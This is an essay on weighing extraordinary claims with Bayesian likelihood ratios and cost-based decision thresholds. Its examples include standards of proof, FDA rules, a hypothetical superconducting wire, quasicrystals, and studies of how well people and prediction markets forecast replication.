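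The philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who make extraordinary claims must do more than show that the claims are physically possible or that current evidence fails to rule them out (Thorstad 2023, *Epistemics*). One of his examples is the economist Robin Hanson, who put the number of reported UFO sightings since 1940 at over 100,000. Hanson guessed that at least a thousand of these were both hard to explain and suggestive of amazing abilities, and he gave substantial weight to the idea that secret devices, from Earth or elsewhere, caused some of them. Thorstad objects that Hanson dismissed the usual explanation, honest mistakes, with hardly any argument.

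Arithmetic supports Thorstad. If one mistaken sighting in a hundred looked inexplicable, mistakes alone would produce about a thousand such reports out of 100,000. Nobody has measured that rate, but Hanson was asking others to give up the ordinary explanation, so he needed to show that the rate is much lower. Showing that a claim is possible only shows that its probability isn't zero, which is rarely enough to act on.

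### What courts and drug regulators require

How probable a claim must be before people act on it depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Suppose that acting on a false claim costs a, and failing to act on a true one costs b. If the claim has probability p, acting costs (1 − p) × a on average, and not acting costs p × b. Acting is the better choice when

p > a / (a + b).

American courts use three standards of proof. Burger (1979), in *Addington v. Texas*, explains them as ways to divide the risk of error between the two sides. In an ordinary dispute over money, the person who sues needs only a "preponderance of the evidence", which English lawyers call the balance of probabilities. Wrongly taking a sum from one party is about as bad as wrongly denying it to the other, so the threshold is one half. Criminal courts demand proof beyond reasonable doubt. The English jurist William Blackstone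 wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is therefore ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%, although courts do not state a number.

Frank Addington's mother asked a Texas court to commit him to a mental hospital indefinitely. When the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court, Chief Justice Burger held that a preponderance of the evidence was too low a standard when someone could lose his liberty. But he thought psychiatrists could seldom prove beyond reasonable doubt that someone was both ill and likely to be dangerous, so that standard would keep many people from treatment they badly needed. The Court required an intermediate standard, usually "clear and convincing" evidence. The bar therefore depends partly on what kind of proof anyone could obtain. Burger also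 conceded that no study had tested whether jurors understand the differences between the standards.

Drug regulators set a high bar and require the company to prove its claims, whereas patent examiners start by presuming that the applicant is right. For decades the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally expected two adequate and well-controlled trials before it approved a drug. Since 1997, Congress has allowed it to accept one such trial plus "confirmatory evidence", such as results for closely related drugs or diseases. According to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, the FDA's leaders announced in February 2026 that this exception would become the default.

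In June, the FDA followed with a nonbinding draft, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter thinks the change might require the agency to justify any demand for a second trial. If so, the draft lowers the amount of evidence required and also moves part of the burden of proof from the company to the regulator.

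In the draft, the FDA also ties the bar to a drug's prior probability of working. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) explains that the usual statistical threshold may be too lenient for a drug that was unlikely to work. A useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing it. If a trial detects 90% of effective drugs, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.025, or 36. If half of such drugs work, one pass makes this drug 97% likely to work. If only one in twenty works, one pass raises the probability to 65%, and a second pass in an independent trial raises it to almost 99%.

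The European regulator is stricter about accepting a single study. Clinical Supply Leader reports that the study must be "exceptionally compelling", and that the agency's leaders argued in September 2026 against making one trial a rigid default. American practice had moved toward single studies well before the draft. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, catalogued 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024, and found that from 2017 the most common number of studies behind an approval was one. He worries that this weakens the evidence, but his count doesn't measure how many of the drugs fail to work.

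### Funding a test of a claim one disbelieves

An investor can use the same reasoning about the wire. Suppose that the right to use it in hospital scanners would be worth V if the wire is real and nothing if it isn't. An investor who pays c for a chance p of receiving V gets p × V on average, so paying is worthwhile only if

p > c / V.

The formula p > a / (a + b) gives the same threshold when a is c, the money he loses if he acts on a false claim, and b is V − c, the profit he misses if he turns down a true one.

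Suppose an invention would be worth $100 million if it worked. A laboratory charges $50,000 for a test that always gives the right answer, and the inventor offers to sell the rights untested for $20 million. The test is worth buying if the probability that the invention works is above $50,000/$100 million, or 1 in 2,000. An investor who funded 2,000 such tests would spend $100 million and break even if one invention turned out to be real. Buying the rights untested is worthwhile only if the probability is above $20 million/$100 million, or 1 in 5.

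With a prior of 1 in 22 and a small increase for the patent, the wire had just under a 7% chance of working. So the investor can be 93% sure that it is a dud and still sensibly pay for the test while refusing to buy the rights. Both decisions fit the same belief because their stakes differ.

The 1-in-2,000 threshold applies only if whoever pays for the test receives the whole $100 million. If the investor must still buy the rights for $20 million after a successful test, he gains only $80 million, and the threshold rises to 1 in 1,600. If the inventor raises the price to $95 million after the wire passes, the threshold rises to 1 in 100, so the investor should agree on the price before the test. With the price fixed at $20 million, buying without a test is better than testing first only if he is more than 99.75% sure that the wire works.

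Real tests can be wrong. If this one passes 1% of false claims, the investor will sometimes waste $20 million on a worthless invention, and the chance that the claim is true must be at least about 1 in 320, rather than 1 in 1,600, for the test to be worth its cost.

A decision needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least the odds at the threshold divided by the prior odds. The table applies this to the two priors used earlier for the wire, as if a court had to rule on whether it works.

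| Decision | Probability needed | Likelihood ratio needed from a prior of 1 in 22 | Likelihood ratio needed from a prior of 1 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for the decisive test, then buy for $20 million | 1 in 1,600 | none | 1.25 |
| Buy the rights untested | 1 in 5 | 5.25 | 500 |
| Rule that the wire works in a civil case | 1 in 2 | 21 | 1,999 |
| Rule that it works, with Blackstone's ten to one | 10 in 11 | 210 | 19,990 |

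The last two columns differ because a less probable claim needs stronger evidence to reach the same threshold, which is the Sagan standard. The differences between the rows come from the stakes.

The philosopher of science Larry Laudan drew a related distinction between accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, and pursuing it, which means judging it worth further work. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) traces the idea of weighing the costs of pursuit against its benefits to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who complained that verifying a hypothesis is "so very costly in time, energy, and money". Google's researchers followed this logic when they spent years on cold fusion and then wrote that continued scepticism was justified.

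Laudan himself proposed pursuing the research tradition that had been solving problems fastest. Von Eckardt (1990) criticised this proposal in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*. Laudan's rule doesn't help with an invention like the wire, which has no record of solving problems. Duerr and Fischer compare ideas by the explanatory power, coherence and other theoretical virtues they might turn out to have. A scientist may reasonably prefer this to comparing ideas in dollars, although the virtues are harder to add up.

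Their account also covers choices between projects. If the investor has only $50,000, the wire has to beat the alternatives as well as clear its threshold. A dull battery additive with a 1-in-10 chance of being worth $10 million has an expected value of $1 million, so it would be a better use of the money than the wire if the wire's chance were below 1 in 100.

### Ever larger promises

The threshold c/V falls as the promised payoff rises, so a claimant can lower it just by promising more. If the inventor says that his wire is worth $1 trillion, the threshold for a $50,000 test drops to 1 in 20 million. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an extreme example in his 2009 story "Pascal's Mugging". A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Each time Pascal doubts him, the mugger offers more, until the expected value favours handing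 over the wallet.

The most practical remedy is for the investor to ignore the inventor's figure for V and estimate it himself from what hospitals now spend on the parts the wire would replace. That way the inventor can't inflate the estimate. But an investor who looks only at existing markets will undervalue an invention that creates a new one.

Another remedy is to lower the probability as the promise grows. If inventions worth ten times as much are ten times as rare, the expected value, p × V, stays the same and an inventor gains nothing by exaggerating. But the size of the promise won't lower the probability that much by itself. Suppose 10% of sound inventors and 50% of unsound ones would promise a trillion dollars. The promise then divides the odds that the inventor is sound by five (a likelihood ratio of 0.2), while going from $100 million to $1 trillion multiplies the payoff by 10,000.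 The rest of the reduction has to come from a base rate for inventions of that value.

Ignoring all very small probabilities, as some people would, stops the mugger but goes wrong when there are many small risks. Someone who ignored every danger less likely than 1 in a million would ignore a million independent dangers that each have a 1 in 2 million chance, although there is a 39% chance that at least one of them would happen.

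An investor can also pay in stages, starting with the cheapest informative step. Before he spends $50,000, he can ask to have a technician measure the wire for $100. If the inventor promises a trillion dollars but won't allow the measurement, the investor has a good reason to stop.

### Who should pay for the check

The claimant should usually have to prove the claim, because he can supply the evidence most cheaply. He already has the wire, the data and the recipe. A critic without them might have to spend $50,000 making her own wire and then argue about whether she made it properly.

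Making claimants pay also discourages people who doubt their own claims. Suppose a test costs the inventor $5,000 and he receives $20,000 if the wire passes. By the same formula, entering is worthwhile only if he thinks his chance of passing is above 1 in 4. His willingness to pay is evidence that he believes in the wire, although an inventor who has deceived himself will pay too. Even when he pays, somebody else should choose the samples and the measurements, as the Donut Lab case showed.

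The rule works badly for an inventor who can't afford the test. His lack of money is hardly evidence against the wire, and ignoring that would favour claimants for their wealth rather than the merit of their claims. If the claim's probability clears the threshold, an investor or a public laboratory can pay for the test and recover the cost from any later profits. The inventor can still contribute the sample, the recipe and his time.

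A whistle-blower usually lacks the evidence because the accused has it. An employee who reports that a factory is dumping solvent can't sample its tanks herself. She should have to give specific details, such as which tank and on which nights, and then the regulator should make the factory produce its records. *On the Absence of Evidence* (Tuzet, 2015) argues that missing evidence in a trial can justify a conclusion about what is plausibly true or trigger a presumption about what the court should take as true. If the factory has destroyed its records, their absence may support the employee in both ways.

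When the public may be in danger, the burden of proof should often fall on the people who want to carry on as before. Suppose an engineer reports that a bridge may collapse. Closing it for a day's inspection would cost $200,000, and a collapse would cost $500 million. The city should close it if the probability of collapse is above 1 in 2,500, without waiting for the engineer to prove his case. Closing the bridge permanently would cost far more, so it needs much better evidence. A hoaxer can exploit the low threshold for a short closure, just as an inventor can exploit the promise of a large payoff. The city can protect itself by asking which part is cracked and sending someone to look before it stops the traffic.

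A test may also be worth funding to protect people from a claim that is almost certainly false. A $50,000 test that kept small investors from putting $1 million into a worthless device would save them twenty times its cost. Each investor would gain too little to pay for the test alone, which is a reason for a regulator or a newspaper to fund it.

Inventors often give trade secrecy as a reason for not supplying evidence. It can be a good reason to withhold a recipe, since competitors could use it once it was public, but not to refuse a measurement of a finished wire. A laboratory that needs to know more can sign a confidentiality agreement. The inventor of the wire also has a patent, so he can hardly say the patented recipe is secret.

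Suppose that 90% of inventors whose wires don't work and 80% of those whose wires do would keep the recipe secret. Secrecy about the recipe then has a likelihood ratio of 0.89, so it barely changes the odds that the wire works. Suppose also that 70% of the first group but only 5% of the second would refuse to let anyone measure a finished wire. That refusal has a likelihood ratio of 0.07, so it divides the odds by 14. An inventor with an excellent reason for withholding evidence has still not supplied any, so his claim remains as improbable as before.

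### Shechtman's quasicrystals

A high bar also keeps out some true claims. On 8 April 1982 the Israeli materials scientist Dan Shechtman fired electrons through an alloy of aluminium and manganese at the National Bureau of Standards and saw a pattern of sharp spots with tenfold symmetry. Sharp spots meant an ordered crystal, and crystallographers held that every crystal was a repeating pattern. But repeating patterns can't have fivefold or tenfold symmetry, for the same reason that regular pentagonal tiles can't cover a floor without gaps. Physics Today's *Nobel Prize in Chemistry honors the discovery of quasicrystals* (2011) reports that Shechtman wrote "10fold???" in his notebook.

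The obvious explanation was twinning, in which several ordinary crystals grow together and imitate a forbidden symmetry. Shechtman checked for it the same day. Twins would have produced different diffraction spots from different parts of the sample, but he traced all the spots to one grain. He also got the whole pattern with a beam only 20 nanometres wide, too narrow to cover several twins.

After Dan Shechtman observed a forbidden symmetry in an alloy, his colleagues told him to read a textbook, and he was eventually out of his research group, according to Howes (2011). The *Journal of Applied Physics* rejected his paper as unlikely to interest physicists. The paper was a long treatise on many forms of the alloy, so the rejection may have been due as much to its presentation as to disbelief. He and his co-author Ilan Blech, with two more collaborators, cut it to three pages about the symmetry.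 *Physical Review Letters* published that version in November 1984, two and a half years after the observation.

Six weeks later the physicists Paul Steinhardt and Dov Levine published a theory of materials that are ordered but never repeat, which they called quasicrystals. They had calculated the diffraction pattern of such a material before they saw Shechtman's, and the two nearly matched. The match was strong evidence because their prediction didn't depend on his microscope and was specific enough that it could have been wrong. The theory also made his claim less improbable by showing how atoms could produce such a pattern.

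Many crystallographers still had reasonable doubts. The samples were too small for X-ray diffraction, their most trusted method, and rapid cooling had left flaws that blurred the spots. Linus Pauling, who had won a Nobel Prize in chemistry, thought that an ordinary crystal with a repeating unit of about a thousand atoms could explain the pattern. In 1987 An-Pang Tsai and colleagues in Japan found a quasicrystal of aluminium, copper and iron that stayed stable and grew into large, nearly perfect grains. Precise measurements on such grains showed that Pauling's repeating unit would need hundreds of thousands of atoms. Most sceptics then accepted the discovery, though Pauling, who died in 1994, never did. In 1992 the International Union of Crystallography changed its definition of a crystal to include quasicrystals. Shechtman received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the discovery (Royal Swedish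 Academy of Sciences, *The Discovery of Quasicrystals*, 2011).

Crystallographers who withheld acceptance until 1987 were reasonable to do so. Sven Lidin, a member of the prize committee, told Howes that there were "so many good reasons why he was wrong". The mistake was to discourage further investigation. Shechtman took a day to check for twinned crystals, and other microscopists could easily have repeated the check. Lidin also says that others had seen such patterns before Shechtman, who was the first to acknowledge that they meant something.

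Shechtman's story is weak evidence for other improbable claims, though people who make them like to cite it. Suppose scientists and inventors make 1,000 outrageous claims, of which 5 are true. People retell 4 of the true ones, because a lone scientist who was right makes a good story, and 10 of the 995 false ones, such as N-rays and cold fusion. Someone who judges by the stories will think that 29% of outrageous claims are true (4 in 14), when the real share is 0.5%.

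Stories of vindicated claims also leave out true claims that people abandoned. A microscopist who saw a quasicrystal's tenfold diffraction pattern before 1982 but attributed it to twinning would not appear in them, so we can't use them to estimate how many discoveries a high bar has prevented. A better way to find out is to fund tests of a random sample of rejected claims and count how many succeed.

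## How can all these signs be combined into one judgement?

Bayes' rule combines signs by multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio of each sign in turn. Nobody has measured most of these ratios, so the figures for the inventor's wire are illustrative, but they show which signs could change the answer.

### The wire in numbers

Suppose a reader knows only that a stranger has announced a wire that superconducts at room temperature and ordinary pressure. She puts the probability that the claim is true at 1 in 1,000. The rule of succession gave 1 in 22, but that rule gives too high a probability to a kind of claim that has never yet succeeded.

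The dense text gets a ratio of 1, because lay readers find sound physics papers and empty ones about equally hard to follow. The patent gets 1.5. The three specialists who doubt the inventor have read one another's comments, so she counts them as one and a half independent opinions and divides the odds by 8. His two supporters have only read his paper, and she lets them double the odds, so the experts' combined ratio is 0.25. A year has passed and he still hasn't shown anyone a sample. If that would happen with 10% of inventors who have a working wire and 70% of those who don't, the ratio is 1/7.

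| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the wire works |
|---|---|---|
| The announcement alone | | 1 in 1,000 |
| Dense text | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Patent | 1.5 | 1 in 670 |
| Split among experts | 0.25 | 1 in 2,700 |
| No sample after a year | 1/7 | 1 in 19,000 |
| An outside laboratory's own wire passes | 800 | 4% |
| A second, fully independent pass | 800 | 97% |

In the last two rows, an outside laboratory makes its own wire from the recipe and tests both its resistance and its response to a magnet. The wire passes with probability 0.8 if the claim is true, since a good laboratory may still miss a step, and 0.001 if it is false. One pass therefore multiplies the odds by 800, but the claim is still probably false. A second pass makes it very probably true, but only if the two laboratories share no source of error. If a tenth of false passes have a cause that both laboratories share,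 the second pass multiplies the odds by only about 8, and the probability that the claim is true reaches only 25%.

A failure in the first laboratory would have divided the odds by 5, from 1 in 19,000 to about 1 in 93,000. This would have made little practical difference, because nobody was going to buy the wire even at the higher odds.

### Which inputs matter

The next table changes one input at a time and shows the probability after a single pass, which was 4% with the original figures.

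| Input | Original figure | Figures tried | Probability after one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 22 | 0.04% to 67% |
| Chance that a false claim passes | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% to 30% |
| No sample after a year | 1/7 | 1/20 to 1/2 | 1.5% to 13% |
| Split among experts | 0.25 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 1.7% to 8% |
| Patent | 1.5 | 1 to 3 | 2.8% to 8% |
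| Chance that a true claim passes | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1 | 2.6% to 5% |

The prior and the false pass rate matter most, so a reader with an hour should use it to check how similar claims have fared and how the test could go wrong, since deciding whether the patent deserves 1.5 or 3 would mostly waste that time. If the laboratory had measured only resistance, the false pass rate might be nearer the 3% that Yuan and colleagues saw in their mixtures of metal and insulator. After a pass, the claim about the wire would then have about a 1 in 700 chance of being true.

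Errors in the weaker signs can also add up. If all four ratios were too low by a factor of 2, the probability before any test would be about 1 in 1,200 instead of 1 in 19,000. An investor who needs at least a 1 in 5 chance before buying the rights would still refuse.

### Counting one fact twice

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each one measures what a sign adds to the signs already counted. Suppose the three specialists doubt the inventor only because he has no sample, and would doubt anyone else without one. Their doubts add no evidence once the reader has counted the missing sample. Leaving out their ratio of 0.25 raises the probability before the test from 1 in 19,000 to 1 in 4,700, and the probability after one pass from 4% to 15%.

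Counting the same evidence more than once can also favour the inventor. A magazine profile, an innovation prize and a government grant may all rest on the patent, so a reader who gives each a likelihood ratio of 1.5 more than triples the odds because of one document. She can avoid this by noting beside each sign what its author had looked at, then crossing out any sign that depends on something already on the list.

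### An order of work

The arithmetic is quick. Most of the work is in deciding what to put into it, and some steps can make later ones unnecessary.

1. Split the claim into parts. The probabilities for the wire concern only whether it superconducts. Whether a factory could make it cheaply is a separate question.
2. Find the extraordinary part, and ignore evidence that supports only the others. Donut Lab's fast-charging test was sound, but ordinary lithium-ion cells can charge fast too.
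3. Look for the cheapest test that a false claim would probably fail. This should come before any study of credentials, because a good test can make them irrelevant, as the computer check of the Riemann proof did. For a finished wire, the test is a $100 measurement.
4. Ask who benefits, including who chose the sample, who chose the measurement and who decided what to publish. Critics can have interests too.
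5. Discount support that depends on other support, by asking each supporter what he examined himself.
6. Set the threshold for the decision at hand, which depends on what each mistake would cost. At 1 in 19,000 the wire does not justify a $50,000 test for an investor whose threshold is 1 in 1,600. At 4%, after another laboratory's pass, it justifies a second test but not buying the rights.
7. Write down what would change the verdict. The reader of the wire claim might write that she will take it seriously if a technician she trusts measures a sample, and believe it after passes in two laboratories that share neither materials nor methods.

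The last step is easy to skip, but it matters because people can easily explain away a result after they have seen it. A written condition also protects the inventor, since a critic who has named the test that would satisfy her can't easily ask for another once the inventor passes it.

### When to stop

It makes sense for a reader to stop investigating when no step within her means would move the probability past her threshold. Going from 1 in 19,000 to 1 in 5 would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 4,700. More interviews with the inventor won't provide that, so she should stop reading and wait for a laboratory to test the claim.

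An undecided claim can have a probability far below 50%. If an untested wire has a 1 in 19,000 chance of working, that chance stays the same until new evidence turns up. She can reasonably say both that she doesn't know whether the wire works and that she would bet heavily against it.

Sometimes the evidence doesn't settle the question. After the wire passes one test, a reader who began at 1 in 22 would give the claim a 67% chance of being true, and one who began at 1 in 100,000 would give it 0.04%. If both priors are defensible and nobody will pay for a second test, the reader should report the range. A person with no decision to make can stop there and note what to watch for, such as a second laboratory's result. Someone who has to decide should first check whether both ends of the range lead to the same choice. If they don't, a smaller or reversible step, such as an option to buy later,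 may be available.

### Laypeople as judges of research

The method depends on how accurate people's estimates are. The best data on this come from the social sciences, where researchers have asked people to predict which published findings would replicate.

In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* (2020), Suzanne Hoogeveen, Alexandra Sarafoglou and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers of the University of Amsterdam gave 233 people without a doctorate in psychology plain descriptions of 27 well-known findings. Each description covered the hypothesis, how researchers had tested it and what they had found. The participants came from an online marketplace for small tasks, social media and the university's first-year students, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn't Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research*. Large projects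 had already repeated the studies, and 14 of the findings had held up.

Their predictions were right 59% of the time. A second group, which also learned how strong the original evidence was, was right 67% of the time. Predicting success every time would have scored 52%, so an individual's intuition was only slightly better than no judgement. The participants were also too optimistic. In an interview for Social Science Space's *What Does It Mean If the Public is Decent at Predicting Replication?* (2020), Hoogeveen and Sarafoglou said participants predicted a success rate of around 75%.

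The group as a whole did better. Bayesian Spectacles' *Preprint* ranked the findings by the participants' average confidence. Nine of the ten most trusted findings had replicated, as had five of the 13 in the middle and none of the four least trusted. Findings that replicated were therefore about eight times as likely to be in the top ten (9 of 14) as findings that didn't (1 of 13). That ratio is rough because there were so few studies. If one more finding in the top ten had failed to replicate, the ratio would have roughly halved.

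### Prediction markets

A prediction market lets people bet on an outcome. In the research markets, traders buy and sell contracts that pay one token if a finding replicates and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 0.63 is roughly a forecast of a 63% chance of replication. Anna Dreber and colleagues ran such markets alongside a large psychology replication project, and Colin Camerer and colleagues did the same for economics and for social-science papers in *Science* and *Nature*. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled these with a fourth project, for 103 findings in all. The traders, mostly academics, had also answered a survey. The last column of the table gives the score of someone who made the same prediction for every finding and happened to choose the better one.

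| Findings | Number | Replicated | Market right | Survey right | Best single guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, papers from 2008 | 40 | 38% | 70% | 58% | 63% |
| Economics | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Psychology, older and newer papers | 24 | 46% | 75% | 67% | 54% |
| Social science in *Science* and *Nature* | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% | 62% |
| All | 103 | 49% | 73% | 66% | 51% |

The markets did well overall, but unevenly. In economics they did no better than predicting success every time, and in the first psychology project they were only slightly ahead of predicting failure every time. Replication Index's *Prediction Markets of Replicability* criticizes the markets for the psychology result. Market prices and survey answers also had a correlation of about 0.84, so either one adds very little evidence to the other.

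In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues had 162 social scientists trade on whether 41 online experiments would replicate. They then repeated the 12 experiments with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and two chosen at random. Ten of the top 12 replicated, as did four of the bottom 12. Among those 24, a high price was about 3.6 times as common for findings that replicated as for findings that didn't. The same ratio for the laboratory test of the wire was 800.

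Prediction markets, like laypeople, overestimate how many findings will replicate. In the pooled data, the average price implied a 63% chance of replication, but 49% of the findings replicated. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) covered studies in psychology and decision-making. Traders expected 70% of them to replicate, and 57% did. The correlation between price and outcome was 0.43, but with so few studies the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.69. The researchers concluded that repeating a study is much more informative than forecasting the result.

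### SCORE and the machines

SCORE, funded by DARPA, tried forecasting on a much larger scale. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) describes two teams that forecast the replicability of 3,000 papers. One used surveys and markets, and the other had small groups discuss each claim before giving their estimates. Only 37 high-powered replications were available to check their accuracy. Given one finding that replicated and one that didn't, each method ranked the replicated one higher about 76% of the time. As yes-or-no predictions, the market team's forecasts were right 73% of the time and the discussion groups' 68%.

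Computers did worse, and the three automated systems in Rajtmajer and colleagues' *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (2026) could not distinguish findings that replicated from those that didn't. The Center for Open Science then ran a public competition in three rounds, judged by the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. None of the 10 teams beat that in the first round, but all 15 did in the second, when they could train on the first round's results. The organisers want scores consistently below 0.20 before they would call automated forecasts a workable way to evaluate research.

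The third round used 41 health-behaviour claims from a different project, and only 8 of 15 teams beat 0.25. The small sample may explain part of the drop. The teams may also have expected too many successes, since 46% of these claims replicated, compared with 52% and 55% in the earlier rounds.

### Betting on LK-99

LK-99 tested prediction markets outside social science. The main market was on Manifold, where people bet with play money. Manifold's *Will the LK-99 room temp, ambient pressure superconductivity pre-print replicate before 2025?* (2023) required convincing evidence of zero resistance, a phase change and the expulsion of magnetic fields for a yes. It attracted about 6,600 traders and closed with the answer no.

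Accounts differ on how high the prices went. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, in The Intrinsic Perspective's *LK-99 as a cautionary tale for prediction markets*, describes a spike to 66% at 11 p.m. on 31 July 2023. Eight minutes earlier, the founder of a frozen-coffee company, who had an undergraduate degree in physics, had posted about a theoretical preprint, and the post went viral. Hoel guesses that practically none of the bettors could understand the preprint. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 8/28/23*, gives highs in the 40s on Manifold and in the 40s to 50s on two real-money markets, and says that prices had since fallen to between 5% and 10%.

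Alexander also changed his mind about the markets. On 31 July, in Astral Codex Ten's *Surely Nobody's Going To Rig A US Election To Make A Buck*, he was encouraged that two big markets were within a percentage point of each other, and took this as a sign that they were working. Four weeks later he argued that prices had followed media hype while the best physicists he knew were very sceptical. The markets' agreement was probably not independent confirmation, since traders in both were reading the same posts.

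A Manifold employee who had bet against LK-99 replied to Hoel that the market had been too optimistic because newcomers from Twitter outweighed experienced traders for a week or so. Twice as many people bet on yes as on no. Another commenter on Hoel's post warned against hindsight, since many experts had seemed to find the claim plausible and teams all over China had raced to test it. But the race is weak evidence of what those teams believed, because even a very unlikely claim was worth a week's work.

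Forecasters on another site, Metaculus, were much more cautious. Metaculus' *Will the first independent replication attempt confirm the discovery* (2023) shows a community forecast of 10% from 417 people. Part of the gap exists because the question counted only the first attempt, which can easily fail even if a claim is true. Anyone who quotes a market price should therefore read the exact question and check whether a laboratory result or a popular post last moved the price.

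### From psychology to wires and proofs

These findings apply only partly to devices. About half of the social-science findings replicated, so even a modest sign was useful. A likelihood ratio of 3.6 raises a 50% chance to 78%, but it raises a 1 in 1,000 chance only to about 1 in 280. SCORE's 49% replication rate also doesn't show how often new devices work. Rubin's *Critical Metascience Roundup* summarises Berna Devezer and Erkan Buzbas's argument that replication rates averaged over very different literatures have no stable meaning even within science.

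Lay intuition probably carries over worst to technical claims. People can draw on a lifetime's experience of human behaviour when they judge a psychology study. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims* (Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2023), which collected forecasts from experts and novices about research on the COVID-19 pandemic, suggests that judging some findings may not take expertise. Nobody has comparable experience of electrons in a ceramic. Mathematical proofs are even further from everyday experience, and none of these studies tested forecasts about them. A forecast about a proof written in Lean is useful only until somebody runs the checker.

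The finding most likely to carry over is that people are too optimistic. Laypeople and traders expected too many successes in psychology, and most of the LK-99 markets overestimated the chance of a claim that people badly wanted to be true. A reader can check whether she shares the habit by writing down a probability for every extraordinary claim she meets and working out her Brier score later. For devices, she shouldn't compare that score with 0.25, which is what she would get by always saying 50%. If one such claim in 20 is true, a person who always says 5% scores 0.0475 without knowing anything about any of them, so the reader has shown some skill only if she scores lower than that.
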